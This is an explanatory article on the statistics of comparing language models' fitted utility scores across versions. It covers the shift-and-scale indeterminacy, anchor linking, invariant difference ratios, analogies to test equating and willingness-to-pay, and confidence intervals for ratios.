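# Comparing AI model values across versions with ratios, exchange rates and rank statistics

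## Why utility scores from two model versions are not on a common scale

Developers release new versions of large language models every few months, and retraining can change a model's preferences as well as its abilities. To study those preferences, researchers describe two states of the world, or *outcomes*, ask the model which it prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. They then assign each outcome a utility score, a number fitted so that the model picks higher-scored outcomes more often.

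Subtracting an old model version's utility scores from a new version's doesn't show whether the model's values have changed, because the difference has no definite meaning. Each version's scores have their own zero point and unit, like readings from one thermometer in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and the models' choices alone don't determine how to convert between them. Some statistics need no conversion, including ratios of utility differences, exchange rates between quantities of goods, and correlations of scores or ranks.

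### Forced choices between outcomes

The usual method is forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two outcomes and is not allowed to answer that it is indifferent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied it to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt presented Options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only A or B as a reply.

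One reply from a language model is weak evidence of its preference, because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. Mazeika and colleagues kept temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is, at the common default of 1.0. In most experiments they gave the model each prompt ten times, so that they could measure a preference as a frequency.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked every question in both orders, because some models favor one letter. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and it still answered A after the two were swapped. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B in both orders on close calls. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model that gives the same letter in both orders is indifferent between the options and has no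 other way to express it. Averaging the two orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 split. Utilities fitted with this averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without it, which supports their interpretation.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about at this rate. So the procedure starts with a random selection of pairs, fits provisional scores, and uses the remaining questions on pairs whose scores are close and whose outcomes have been compared only a few times. In the later *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the forced choice and the two orders but let models reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before answering with a letter, which they considered more realistic than a bare one-letter reply.

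### Turning frequencies into scores

The fitting step needs an assumption about how preferences produce choice frequencies, which a *random-utility model* supplies. In this model, the chooser values each outcome at its utility plus random noise, which varies from one occasion to the next, and picks the outcome with the higher total. The wider the gap between two utilities, the less often noise reverses the choice.

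Mazeika and colleagues used a form that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. Every outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. The analyst looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies, and the mean then serves as the outcome's utility score.

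The Bradley–Terry model, the subject of a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, is simpler. It gives each outcome one number u and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)])

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Its inverse gives the gap between two scores as the natural logarithm of the odds, so a split of 73% to 27% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

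Both models compress the data heavily. A full table of choice probabilities for n outcomes has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, while the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1. For 500 outcomes, that is 499 numbers instead of 124,750. Fang and colleagues point out that no list of scores can represent cyclic preferences, such as choosing rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the probability of such a cycle among three outcomes at below 1% for the largest models they tested, so a list of scores is a reasonable summary for those models.

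### What the choices leave open

Both formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score therefore changes no probability, so the zero point is a convention. Fang and colleagues give two common choices, making all the scores sum to zero or assigning zero to one chosen outcome. Either works within a single version, but across versions, a rise in one outcome's score from 0.3 to 0.8 may mean only that the average of the other outcomes has fallen.

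The unit is conventional too. If an analyst multiplies every mean and every standard deviation σ in Thurstone's formula by 3, the numerator and the denominator both triple, so the probability doesn't change. The Bradley–Terry formula has no visible noise term, but the model assumes noise with a standard spread and measures utilities against it. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, describes the same convention in logit models, which economists use to study choices such as travel routes. Analysts usually fix the scale of the noise and estimate all the utility weights, but they could equally fix one weight and estimate the scale. The utility gap that corresponds to a given preference frequency also depends on these choices. A 73% preference is a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model and 0.87 in Thurstone's model with every variance set to 1.

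Choices determine the scores only up to *shift and scale*. An analyst can add the same constant to every score, multiply every score by the same positive number, and adjust the noise to match, without changing how well the scores fit the data.

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order matters, so any renumbering that preserves it is equally good. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also matter. The step from 15° to 25° is twice the step from 17° to 22°, although 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. A list of which outcomes are preferred to which supports only an ordinal scale, and Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility function behind a set of preferences as unique up to any transformation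 that preserves order. Utility scores reach the interval level only through the random-utility model, which infers the distances between outcomes from how often one is chosen over another and an assumed shape for the noise.

### Larger utilities or steadier choices

The free unit matters because choices cannot separate it from *choice consistency*, meaning how reliably a model picks the higher-scored outcome when someone asks repeatedly. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, represents consistency by a number α that multiplies the utilities. For two options the formula becomes

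P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−α[u(x) − u(y)])

At α = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as α grows without limit, the probability of choosing the higher-valued outcome approaches 1. Helzner proved that replacing every utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive, has the same effect on choice probabilities as replacing α with a·α. The constant b cancels in the difference between utilities, and a multiplies α, giving α·a·[u(x) − u(y)]. Doubling all the utilities therefore has the same effect on choices as doubling the consistency α.

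**Example.** An old version of a model prefers A to B in 73% of its replies and B to C in 73%, so its logistic gaps are 1 and 1. A new version has the same preferences 88% of the time, which gives gaps of 2 and 2. (For A against C, the models predict a rise from 88% to 98%.) Every raw gap has doubled, and several accounts of the new version fit equally well:

| Account | Utility gap A to B | Utility gap B to C | Consistency α | Share choosing A over B |
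|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| New version, utilities doubled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| New version, consistency doubled | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| New version, utilities halved and consistency quadrupled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 88% |

In the last row, the outcomes matter half as much to the new version as they did to the old one, and we can't rule that out from the choices alone. But in every row, B lies midway between A and C.

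Choice modellers encountered this problem with human respondents long before anyone fitted utilities to language models. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose explain that a difference in fitted parameters may come from different preferences, different amounts of noise, or both, because the data identify only the product of scale and utility weight. Some researchers had suggested that differences in noise explained most of the variation between respondents, and had built models to separate noise from preferences. Hess and Rose replied that these models fit better because they used more flexible distributions, and that they did not separate the two. They thought separation was possible if a study also used measurements other than choices. The question of whether outcomes matter more to a new model version could therefore have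 a real answer. Bierlaire makes the general point in *Note on the scale parameter* that a scale parameter may exist even if choices cannot identify it.

Experimenters can change how consistently a language model chooses by changing its sampling temperature. When a model replies with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between A and B. Order effects aside, a model that splits 73 to 27 at temperature 1.0 will therefore split 88 to 12 at temperature 0.5, and its Bradley–Terry gaps will double even though the model itself hasn't changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that mean utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, but doubling one set of scores doesn't change a correlation, so that result is no evidence of a stable unit. Helzner also varied temperature, for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two decision tasks, and detected a structured effect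 on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

Successive versions probably differ in consistency. Among the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the larger ones were more decisive and gave steadier answers across variations of the same comparison, and a new version is usually more capable than the one it replaces. If the extra decisiveness only reflects less noise, raw Bradley–Terry scores will still make the new version look more extreme about everything, with good outcomes scored higher and bad ones lower. When choices are perfectly consistent, they show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Helzner notes that if every observed choice goes to a highest-valued option, the fit keeps improving as α grows, so α has no finite best estimate without a prior assumption about it.

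### Linking with anchor outcomes

One remedy is *linking*, which puts the two versions' scores on one scale. The technique comes from test equating in educational measurement. This year's exam has different questions from last year's, so a higher average could mean stronger candidates or an easier exam. Testing organisations therefore repeat some questions in both exams. If the repeated questions are as hard as they were, a difference in how the two groups do on them reflects a difference in ability, and the analyst can calculate the shift and scaling needed to put both sets of results on the same scale.

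For model versions, *anchor outcomes* take the place of the repeated questions. These are outcomes whose utility the analyst assumes to be the same in both versions, and two are enough. With anchors p and q, the analyst multiplies all the new version's scores by

a = [u_old(p) − u_old(q)] / [u_new(p) − u_new(q)]

and then adds whatever constant makes the two scores of q agree. In the example above, taking A and C as anchors gives a = 2/4 = 1/2. The new gaps shrink from 2 and 2 to 1 and 1, and the verdict is that the new version has the same values and applies them more consistently. The analyst put that verdict in at the start, by assuming that the gap between A and C had not changed. Comparing the raw gaps is no more neutral, because it amounts to assuming that choice consistency had not changed.

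Helzner fixes the unit by giving the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Using that convention on two versions of a model would be linking with two anchors, and an error in one anchor would spread to the other scores. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the old version, and the new version differs only in that the worst outcome has fallen to −1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the new utilities are 0, 0.75 and 1, so the middle outcome appears to have gained although only the worst one changed. The anchors must therefore keep the same distance between them as well as the same ranks. Helzner claims comparability only within one experimental design, where every problem draws on the same set of consequences, and does not address comparisons across designs.

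More anchors help up to a point. With twenty, an analyst can find the shift and scale that fit most of them and discard the outliers, much as testing organisations drop a repeated question that has leaked. But a change common to all the anchors produces no outliers. If every utility has doubled and consistency has not changed, a = 1/2 will fit all twenty anchors perfectly, and rescaling will remove the doubling from the results. Examiners also often have outside reasons to trust a repeated question, such as knowing that the syllabus is the same and that nobody has seen the question between exams. Retraining, however, can alter a model's response to any outcome, so the stability of the anchors is part of what the study set out to test.

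### Statistics that need no link

A statistic T computed from one version's utility scores u is *invariant* if rescaling and shifting the scores leaves it unchanged, so that T(a·u + b) = T(u) for every positive a and every b. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that are invariant to changes between equally good representations, such as inches and centimetres for length. Many statisticians reject this as a general prohibition, and researchers routinely average ordinal ratings. The case for it is stronger when comparing two versions, because nobody knows the conversion between their scores. A statistic that depends on the conversion mixes any change in values with the effect of an arbitrary choice of unit.

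The midway position of B is an invariant statistic. As a fraction it is

[u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)]

The fraction (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) stays the same when a·u + b replaces u, because b cancels within each difference and a cancels between the numerator and denominator. The fraction is 1/2 for the old version and 2/4 for the new one. If the new version had preferred A to B 88% of the time but B to C only 73% of the time, its gaps would have been 2 and 1, and the fraction would have fallen to 1/3. Neither a change of unit nor a change in consistency that affected all the outcomes alike could cause that fall. The analyst calculates the fraction separately for each version and compares only the two results, so the comparison doesn't require any outcome to have kept its utility.

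Economists rely on the same cancellation when they estimate what people will pay. In a model Hess considers, a traveller's income multiplies the utility weights of cost, travel time and changes of train by the same factor. Income then affects how predictable the traveller's choices are but not their willingness to pay, which is a ratio of weights. For a shorter journey, it is the weight of time divided by the weight of cost. The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues computed, for instance between lives in different countries, also stay the same when utilities are shifted and rescaled, because quantities with equal utility before the change have equal utility after it. The correlation between two versions' scores stays the same too, and is a natural measure for testing Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models' utilities converge.

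Rank statistics require only an ordinal scale, because they keep their value under any transformation that preserves order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities separately for each model within each subject area, 28 fits in all. It takes high-utility outcomes from the top third of that model's own ranking and low-utility outcomes from the bottom third. These thirds contain the same outcomes whatever zero point and unit the fit uses.

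## Ratios of utility differences

The fraction that placed B midway between A and C is one case of a *difference ratio*, which is one utility difference divided by another from the same model version:

[u(A) − u(B)] / [u(C) − u(D)]

The outcomes in the denominator, C and D, are the *reference pair*, and they must differ in utility. A ratio of 3 means the utility difference between A and B is three times the difference between C and D. A negative ratio means the two differences have opposite signs, for instance because the model prefers C to D but B to A. The same outcome can appear in both differences, as C did in the midpoint fraction.

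### Why shift and scale cancel

Suppose an analyst replaces every score u(x) with a·u(x) + b, where a is positive. The ratio becomes

[(a·u(A) + b) − (a·u(B) + b)] / [(a·u(C) + b) − (a·u(D) + b)]

In each difference b drops out, which leaves a as a common factor:

a·[u(A) − u(B)] / (a·[u(C) − u(D)])

Dividing by a gives the original ratio. Choice consistency α cancels in the same way, because it also multiplies every gap.

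In the Bradley–Terry model, the utility difference between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so two choice frequencies are enough to compute a ratio. If a model prefers A to B in 88% of its replies and C to D in 73%, the differences are 2 and 1 and the ratio is 2. Halving the sampling temperature would double the differences to 4 and 2 and raise the frequencies to 98% and 88%, but the ratio would still be 2.

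### How many ratios there are

Five hundred outcomes have 124,750 gaps, and an analyst could pair these gaps in about 7.8 billion ways. Almost all of the resulting ratios are redundant. Take one reference pair, H and L, with H the more preferred, and compute for every outcome x

r(x) = [u(x) − u(L)] / [u(H) − u(L)]

r(L) is 0 and r(H) is 1 whatever the model prefers, so n outcomes give n − 2 informative ratios, or 498 for 500 outcomes. These ratios are independent because the utility of any outcome other than L and H can change without changing the other outcomes' ratios.

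These n − 2 numbers determine every utility up to shift and scale, because r is the original scores minus u(L), divided by a positive constant. Any other difference ratio can therefore be computed from them as [r(A) − r(B)] / [r(C) − r(D)]. Any statistic T that is unchanged by shift and scale also satisfies T(r) = T(u). For example, a correlation between two versions is the same whether the analyst uses the raw scores or the ratios. Helzner's convention of fixing the best and worst utilities also leaves K − 2 numbers free for K consequences.

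### A ratio as the probability in a gamble

Expected-utility theory gives some of these ratios a concrete meaning. According to the theory, the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Let A be the best of three outcomes and C the worst, and offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The two are equally good when

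u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C)

Subtracting u(C) from both sides gives u(B) − u(C) = p·[u(A) − u(C)], and so

p = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)]

The ratio is the probability of A at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If it falls from 1/2 in the old version to 1/3 in the new one, the new version should accept a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C in place of B, while the old version should refuse that gamble.

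Ratios with four different outcomes can be read similarly. In a gamble with probability p of getting A rather than B, and probability 1 − p of getting D rather than C, the expected gain and the expected loss balance when the difference ratio equals (1 − p)/p. A ratio of 3 thus means that a 25% chance of moving up from B to A makes up for a 75% chance of dropping from C to D.

Researchers use this equation, known as the standard gamble, to measure people's utilities. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) applied it to levels of life satisfaction, with p as the chance of the worse result. Respondents accepted or rejected gambles with p ranging from one in two down to one in a million. The highest p they accepted and the lowest they rejected gave bounds on the p at which they were indifferent.

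If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, the ratios for single outcomes also determine its choices between more complicated gambles. *Measure of Morality* (2025) proves this by replacing each prize in a larger gamble, one at a time, with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Under the independence axiom, replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves the whole gamble equally good. For example, if B is worth a 60% chance of the best outcome, a coin toss between B and the best outcome is worth an 80% chance.

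### Do the fitted utilities predict choices between gambles?

The ratios can be read in terms of gambles only if the utilities fitted to a model's choices between guaranteed outcomes also predict its choices between gambles. The fitting procedure doesn't ensure this. It estimates utility differences from how often the model picks one outcome over another, while the standard gamble estimates them from the risks the model will take. A model could pick A over B as often as it picks B over C, which gives a ratio of 0.5, and still choose B over a gamble between A and C unless the chance of A is at least 80%.

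A utility model can accurately predict choices between outcomes that are certain and still get the ratios of utility differences wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its held-out preferences, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a mean accuracy of 94.4% for seven more recent models, with no fit below 88.9%. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the language model preferred the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Cubing every utility would preserve the order of the outcomes, and therefore this accuracy, but would change nearly every difference ratio. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends confirming that a utility model predicts a language model's risky choices before using it to interpret the language model's attitude to risk.

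Mazeika and colleagues ran a test of this kind with gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". They used the forced-choice procedure to estimate a utility score for each gamble, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes. The mean absolute difference was smaller for more capable models. Across models, it had a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They also tested uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates. The trend was the same but weaker, with a correlation of −0.68.

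So the gamble reading is more accurate for stronger models, but it is less clear how accurate it is. The differences that Mazeika and colleagues plotted lay between about 0.3 and 1.0, on a utility scale that ran from roughly −3 to 3. An error of 0.3 in B's utility would change the implied probability by 5 percentage points if the reference pair spanned the whole scale, and by 30 points if its outcomes were one unit apart. Doubling every utility would also double the error measure, so it can be used to compare models only if every fit sets the unit in the same way. When the probabilities are not stated, a mismatch may also come from the model's beliefs. Helzner found in simulations that realistic amounts of data on such choices barely separate beliefs from utilities.

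Other studies tested the axioms directly, with mixed results for models that answer without reasoning first. These results matter because the usual forced-choice prompt allows only a one-letter reply. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested four axioms that together imply expected-utility maximization. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that didn't, which often failed even basic requirements. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing with a single token largely satisfied the axioms it measured.

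*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found the weakest support for the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. The logistic formula assumes this when a model chooses from more than two options, so a ratio estimated from pairs may not describe choices from a longer list.

The reading can also break down for a model that normally fits it. Tak and colleagues found that the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B treated stated probabilities almost at face value and switched to the gamble close to the point where its expected payoff exceeded the sure amount. After a prompt that induced fear, the model acted as if even high probabilities of winning were low. In that condition the ratio would equal the weight the model gives to a probability, not the probability itself. (How much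 ratios vary between deployment contexts is a separate question.)

One check is to offer each version the gambles that its ratios imply are break-even and see whether it is close to indifferent. Such gambles are more useful as a check than as extra data for the fit, because in Helzner's simulations, replacing some choices with gambles at stated probabilities narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. If the check fails, the difference ratio is still invariant, but it describes only how strongly a model separates one pair of outcomes relative to another in direct choices.

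### A reference pair is also a pair of anchors

Computing r(x) for both versions looks like a way to avoid linking, since no outcome has to keep its utility. The arithmetic, however, is the same as linking with H and L as anchors. After linking, the new version's score for x is

u_old(L) + [u_old(H) − u_old(L)]·r_new(x)

Subtracting the old score leaves

[u_old(H) − u_old(L)]·[r_new(x) − r_old(x)]

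The linked change is therefore the change in the ratio multiplied by a constant. If the ratio rises, the linked utility rises too, and if one method shows no change for an outcome, neither does the other.

Linking the scores and reporting the ratio differ only in what the analyst claims. An analyst who links the scores claims that H and L kept their utilities and that x therefore gained or lost a certain amount, while one who reports the ratio claims that x's position changed relative to H and L, which is true even if H or L moved.

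Suppose a model scores four outcomes O, A, B and C at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and its successor scores them at 5, 8, 11 and 14. The table shows each outcome's distance from O, divided first by B − O and then by C − O.

| Outcome | Old score | New score | Old ratio (B − O) | New ratio (B − O) | Old ratio (C − O) | New ratio (C − O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
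| B | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 14 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

With B − O as the denominator, A stays at 0.5 and C falls from 2 to 1.5, so the new version seems to care less about C. With C − O as the denominator, A rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and B from 0.5 to 0.67, so the new version seems to care more about A and B. Both sets of ratios are correct, and each can be calculated from the other. The scores show that the outcomes moved relative to one another, but not which one moved.

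The proportions of the three gaps describe the change without requiring a reference pair. The gaps from O to A, A to B and B to C were in the proportion 1:1:2 and are now 1:1:1. The gap from B to C has shrunk relative to the other two, or the other two have grown relative to it.

Which outcomes appear to move depends on the reference pair. If the pair is drawn from O, A and B, only C appears to move, but if it includes C, both of the remaining outcomes do. Concluding that C moved because one change is simpler than two assumes something about how retraining works. A developer who had trained the new version to care more about a subject that A and B share would have good reason to think that A and B moved instead.

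### The same problem in test theory

Psychometricians encountered this problem when looking for exam questions that are unusually hard for one group of candidates. Many use the Rasch model, which replaces the two utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula with a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty δ. The answers again determine only differences, so if the groups may differ in ability, the zero point of each group's scale can be chosen separately.

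*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) illustrates the consequence with an invented three-question arithmetic test. DIF stands for differential item functioning, which means that a question behaves differently in two groups. Among pupils finishing primary school, question 1, a plain subtraction, is easier than question 2 by 0.5 and easier than question 3 by 1. Among pupils in their first year of secondary school, question 1 is harder than question 2 by 1 and harder than question 3 by 0.5. The distance between questions 2 and 3 is 0.5 in both groups.

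An analyst could use questions 2 and 3 as anchors, because most questions are probably stable, and conclude that question 1 changed. A subject expert might instead anchor on question 1, because simple subtraction should be easy for both groups, whereas question 2 requires knowing the order of operations. The two analyses fit the data equally well because they are the same model with different zero points. But with the same pass mark, half of the secondary group passes in the first analysis and about 10% in the second.

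Real exams have the same problem. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2015) analyzes the answers of 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers to six questions, comparing trainees with a vocational education to those who came straight from secondary school. Three standard methods all flagged questions 14, 16, 22 and 24. When Bechger and Maris removed 14 and 16 and reran the methods, 22 and 24 were no longer flagged, but question 3 now was.

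Bechger and Maris attribute the problem to the aim of the standard tests rather than to their methods. These tests look for a change in the difficulty of a single question, which the data do not determine. Bechger and Maris propose testing whether the difference in difficulty between two questions is the same in both groups. Questions whose differences from one another are the same in both groups form a cluster. Among the trainee teachers, question 3 was a cluster by itself, questions 14 and 16 formed a second, and questions 20, 22 and 24 formed a third.

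The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong candidates from weak ones equally sharply. A more general model, the two-parameter logistic, lets the sharpness vary, and then the unit of the ability scale is free as well as the zero point. Bechger and Maris show that distances between difficulties are no longer determined in this model, and that only relative distances are:

(δ_i − δ_j) / (δ_A − δ_B)

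This is a difference ratio, with A and B as the reference pair. They suggest extending their test to every possible reference pair. In the four-outcome example, which has the same structure, O, A and B form a cluster because the proportions between their gaps did not change, and C lies outside it. Because the unit is free, any two outcomes can be made to match by rescaling, so a cluster needs at least three outcomes to be informative.

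Some psychometricians assume that the largest cluster contains the unchanged questions, because they think changed questions must be a minority. Bechger and Maris reply that data cannot prove or refute this view, and that a question in the minority on one test might be in the majority on another. Sometimes no cluster has a majority. When Bechger and Maris compared 12-year-olds who took a 15-question reasoning test on a computer with others who took it on paper, they found three apparent clusters, of seven, five and three questions. This assumption is at least as doubtful for model versions, because the researcher chose the list of outcomes. Adding many outcomes similar to C could make C's side the majority.

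### Willingness to pay

Choice modellers had already learned not to compare raw utility weights between groups. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that the weights estimated by a logit model shrink as the variance of the noise grows. Two groups of shoppers with identical preferences can therefore have different weights if one chooses less predictably.

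Travellers' willingness to pay for a shorter journey, the weight of time (β_time) divided by the weight of cost (β_cost), avoids the problem. The scale parameter μ, which is larger when choices are less noisy, multiplies both estimated weights and cancels:

(μ·β_time) / (μ·β_cost) = β_time / β_cost

Suppose one group's estimated weights are −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per dollar, and another's are −0.05 and −0.25. Both groups would pay 20 cents to save a minute. The second group's weights are half as large, as they would be with twice as much noise.

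Willingness to pay is a difference ratio, because each weight is the utility difference made by one extra minute or one extra dollar. Tak and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to measure loss aversion in the language model Qwen3-4B. They offered it coin tosses with a possible gain and a possible loss, estimated how each affected the chance that the model would accept, and divided the weight on losses by the weight on gains. They found little sign of loss aversion. With a fear-inducing prompt, the model rejected every gamble, so they could no longer estimate the ratio. Even with less extreme choices, a ratio has sampling error, which grows when the denominator is close to zero.

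When a ratio changes, it is also still unclear which of its two utility differences changed. If travellers' willingness to pay for a shorter journey rises from 20 to 30 cents a minute, they may have come to care more about time or less about money. Economists still report the figure because it is useful to know what people would give up, and they don't need to assume that a dollar matters as much as it used to. An analyst comparing model versions can likewise choose a reference pair of outcomes whose utility difference readers understand, and state every change relative to that difference.

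## When difference ratios mislead

Rescaling the scores doesn't change a difference ratio, but sampling error can change it a lot. If a model is almost indifferent between the two reference outcomes, the analyst divides by a number close to zero, and a small error in that number becomes a large error in the ratio. Even a precise ratio can mislead if no single set of utilities fits the model's answers, because the ratio then depends on which questions the analyst asked.

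### Dividing by a small difference

Suppose an analyst estimates a ratio's numerator as 1.0 and its denominator as 0.2, which gives a ratio of 5. Each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.15. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 is a 55–45 split, and measuring it this precisely takes about 180 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the denominator runs from −0.09 to 0.49. With the numerator held at 1.0, the ratio would be 2.5 if the true denominator were 0.4, 100 if it were 0.01, and −100 if it were −0.01.

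The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out a confidence interval for such cases that avoids division. If the true ratio is ρ, then the true numerator minus ρ times the true denominator is zero. The analyst tests each possible ρ in this way and keeps those for which the estimate N − ρD lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(N − ρD)² ≤ 1.96² · (s_N² + ρ²·s_D² − 2ρ·s_ND)

Here s_N and s_D are the standard errors of the numerator and denominator, and s_ND is the covariance of their errors. The covariance is zero if the errors are independent, but they usually aren't when the two share an outcome.

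When ρ is very large, the terms in ρ² outweigh the rest and the condition becomes D² ≤ 1.96²·s_D². So if the denominator is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, every sufficiently large ratio, positive or negative, passes the test and the interval is unbounded. In the example, the denominator is only 1.33 standard errors from zero. With independent errors, the 95% set contains every ratio above 1.9 or below −10.5. If the denominator were 2.0 with the same standard errors, the ratio would be 0.5 and the interval would run from 0.34 to 0.68.

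Many analysts use the delta method instead, which treats the ratio as a straight-line function of its two parts near the estimate. It always gives a finite interval, here from −2.5 to 12.5. That interval includes zero, although the numerator is almost seven standard errors from zero, and it excludes 20, which is consistent with the data. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) cites a theorem that a valid method must be able to return an infinite interval when the denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero. Other shortcuts do worse. Simulations in *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) found that the most common methods, one of which ignores the denominator's sampling error, can give intervals that miss the true ratio far more often than they should.

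The delta method works well when the denominator is far enough from zero. Carson and Czajkowski cite a threshold of 8.75 standard errors. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, consider 6 to 8 acceptable. They also object to Fieller's formula because it assumes exactly normal errors, whereas errors in estimates from choice data only approach normality as the sample grows. Their objection is a reason to distrust the exact endpoints of a Fieller interval in a small sample, but it doesn't make a ratio reliable when its denominator may be zero.

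### Averages that don't exist

When an analyst has many ratios, for instance one for each wording of a prompt, their mean may not exist. *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* (Daly, Hess and Train, 2012) studies this problem in models where the weight on cost varies between travellers. Each traveller's willingness to pay is a ratio with that weight as its denominator, and transport planners want the mean over all travellers.

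Daly, Hess and Train proved that if the cost weight has a positive density at zero, willingness to pay has neither a finite mean nor a finite variance. Suppose the denominator is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It lies between 1/2 and 1 half the time, between 1/4 and 1/2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each range is half as likely as the one before, but its ratios are twice as large, so every range adds the same amount to the mean. Because there are infinitely many ranges, the mean is infinite.

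A simulation may not reveal the problem, because any finite set of draws has a finite mean. Daly, Hess and Train fixed the weight on travel time at −0.05 per minute, drew ten million cost weights from each of three distributions, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the resulting values, in pounds, of an hour of travel time.

| Distribution of cost weight | True mean | True variance | Average simulated mean | Standard deviation of the mean across runs | Median |
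|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −1 to 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 60.23 | 13.92 | 6.00 |
| Triangular, −1 to 0 | Finite | Infinite | 8.32 | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| Normal, mean −0.5, standard deviation 0.3 | Undefined | Undefined | 1.88 | 6.57 | 5.60 |

An analyst who ran the normal case only once might have got a plausible figure and stopped there. Discarding extreme draws makes the results look better but doesn't solve the problem. When Daly, Hess and Train removed 1% of the draws in the normal case, the simulated mean was 7.24 in every run. But the variance fell from 1,955 to 171 when they removed 10% instead of 1%, so it depended heavily on how many draws they chose to discard.

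The same problem arises with language models when an analyst averages ratios over prompts or reference pairs and some denominators are close to zero. A few very large ratios can then determine the average. This can happen with ratio shifts across deployment contexts, which have a heavy upper tail.

### Keeping ratios stable

The best protection is a reference pair whose two outcomes are far apart in both versions. Both versions need checking because retraining may have brought the outcomes together or reversed their order. A reversal changes the sign of the ratio even if the numerator stays the same.

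The pair can also be too far apart. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that near-unanimous choices carry little information. For a pair that the model compares directly, the Bradley–Terry gap is largest relative to its standard error when the model picks the better outcome about 92% of the time. With 100 replies, that gap is 6.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.0 for a 55–45 split. The largest gap in a sample is probably due in part to luck, so the analyst should choose the pair using one set of replies and measure its gap with another.

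Carson and Czajkowski suggest estimating willingness to pay with the cost weight written as an exponential, which forces it to have the expected sign. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar tested this on a Swiss survey of rail travellers. In samples drawn from 50 of them, the mean value of an hour's travel was 636 francs, against an estimate of 34. When the data favoured the wrong sign, the constrained weight approached zero and the ratio became extremely large. In comparisons of model versions, such a constraint would also hide a reversal of preference between the reference outcomes.

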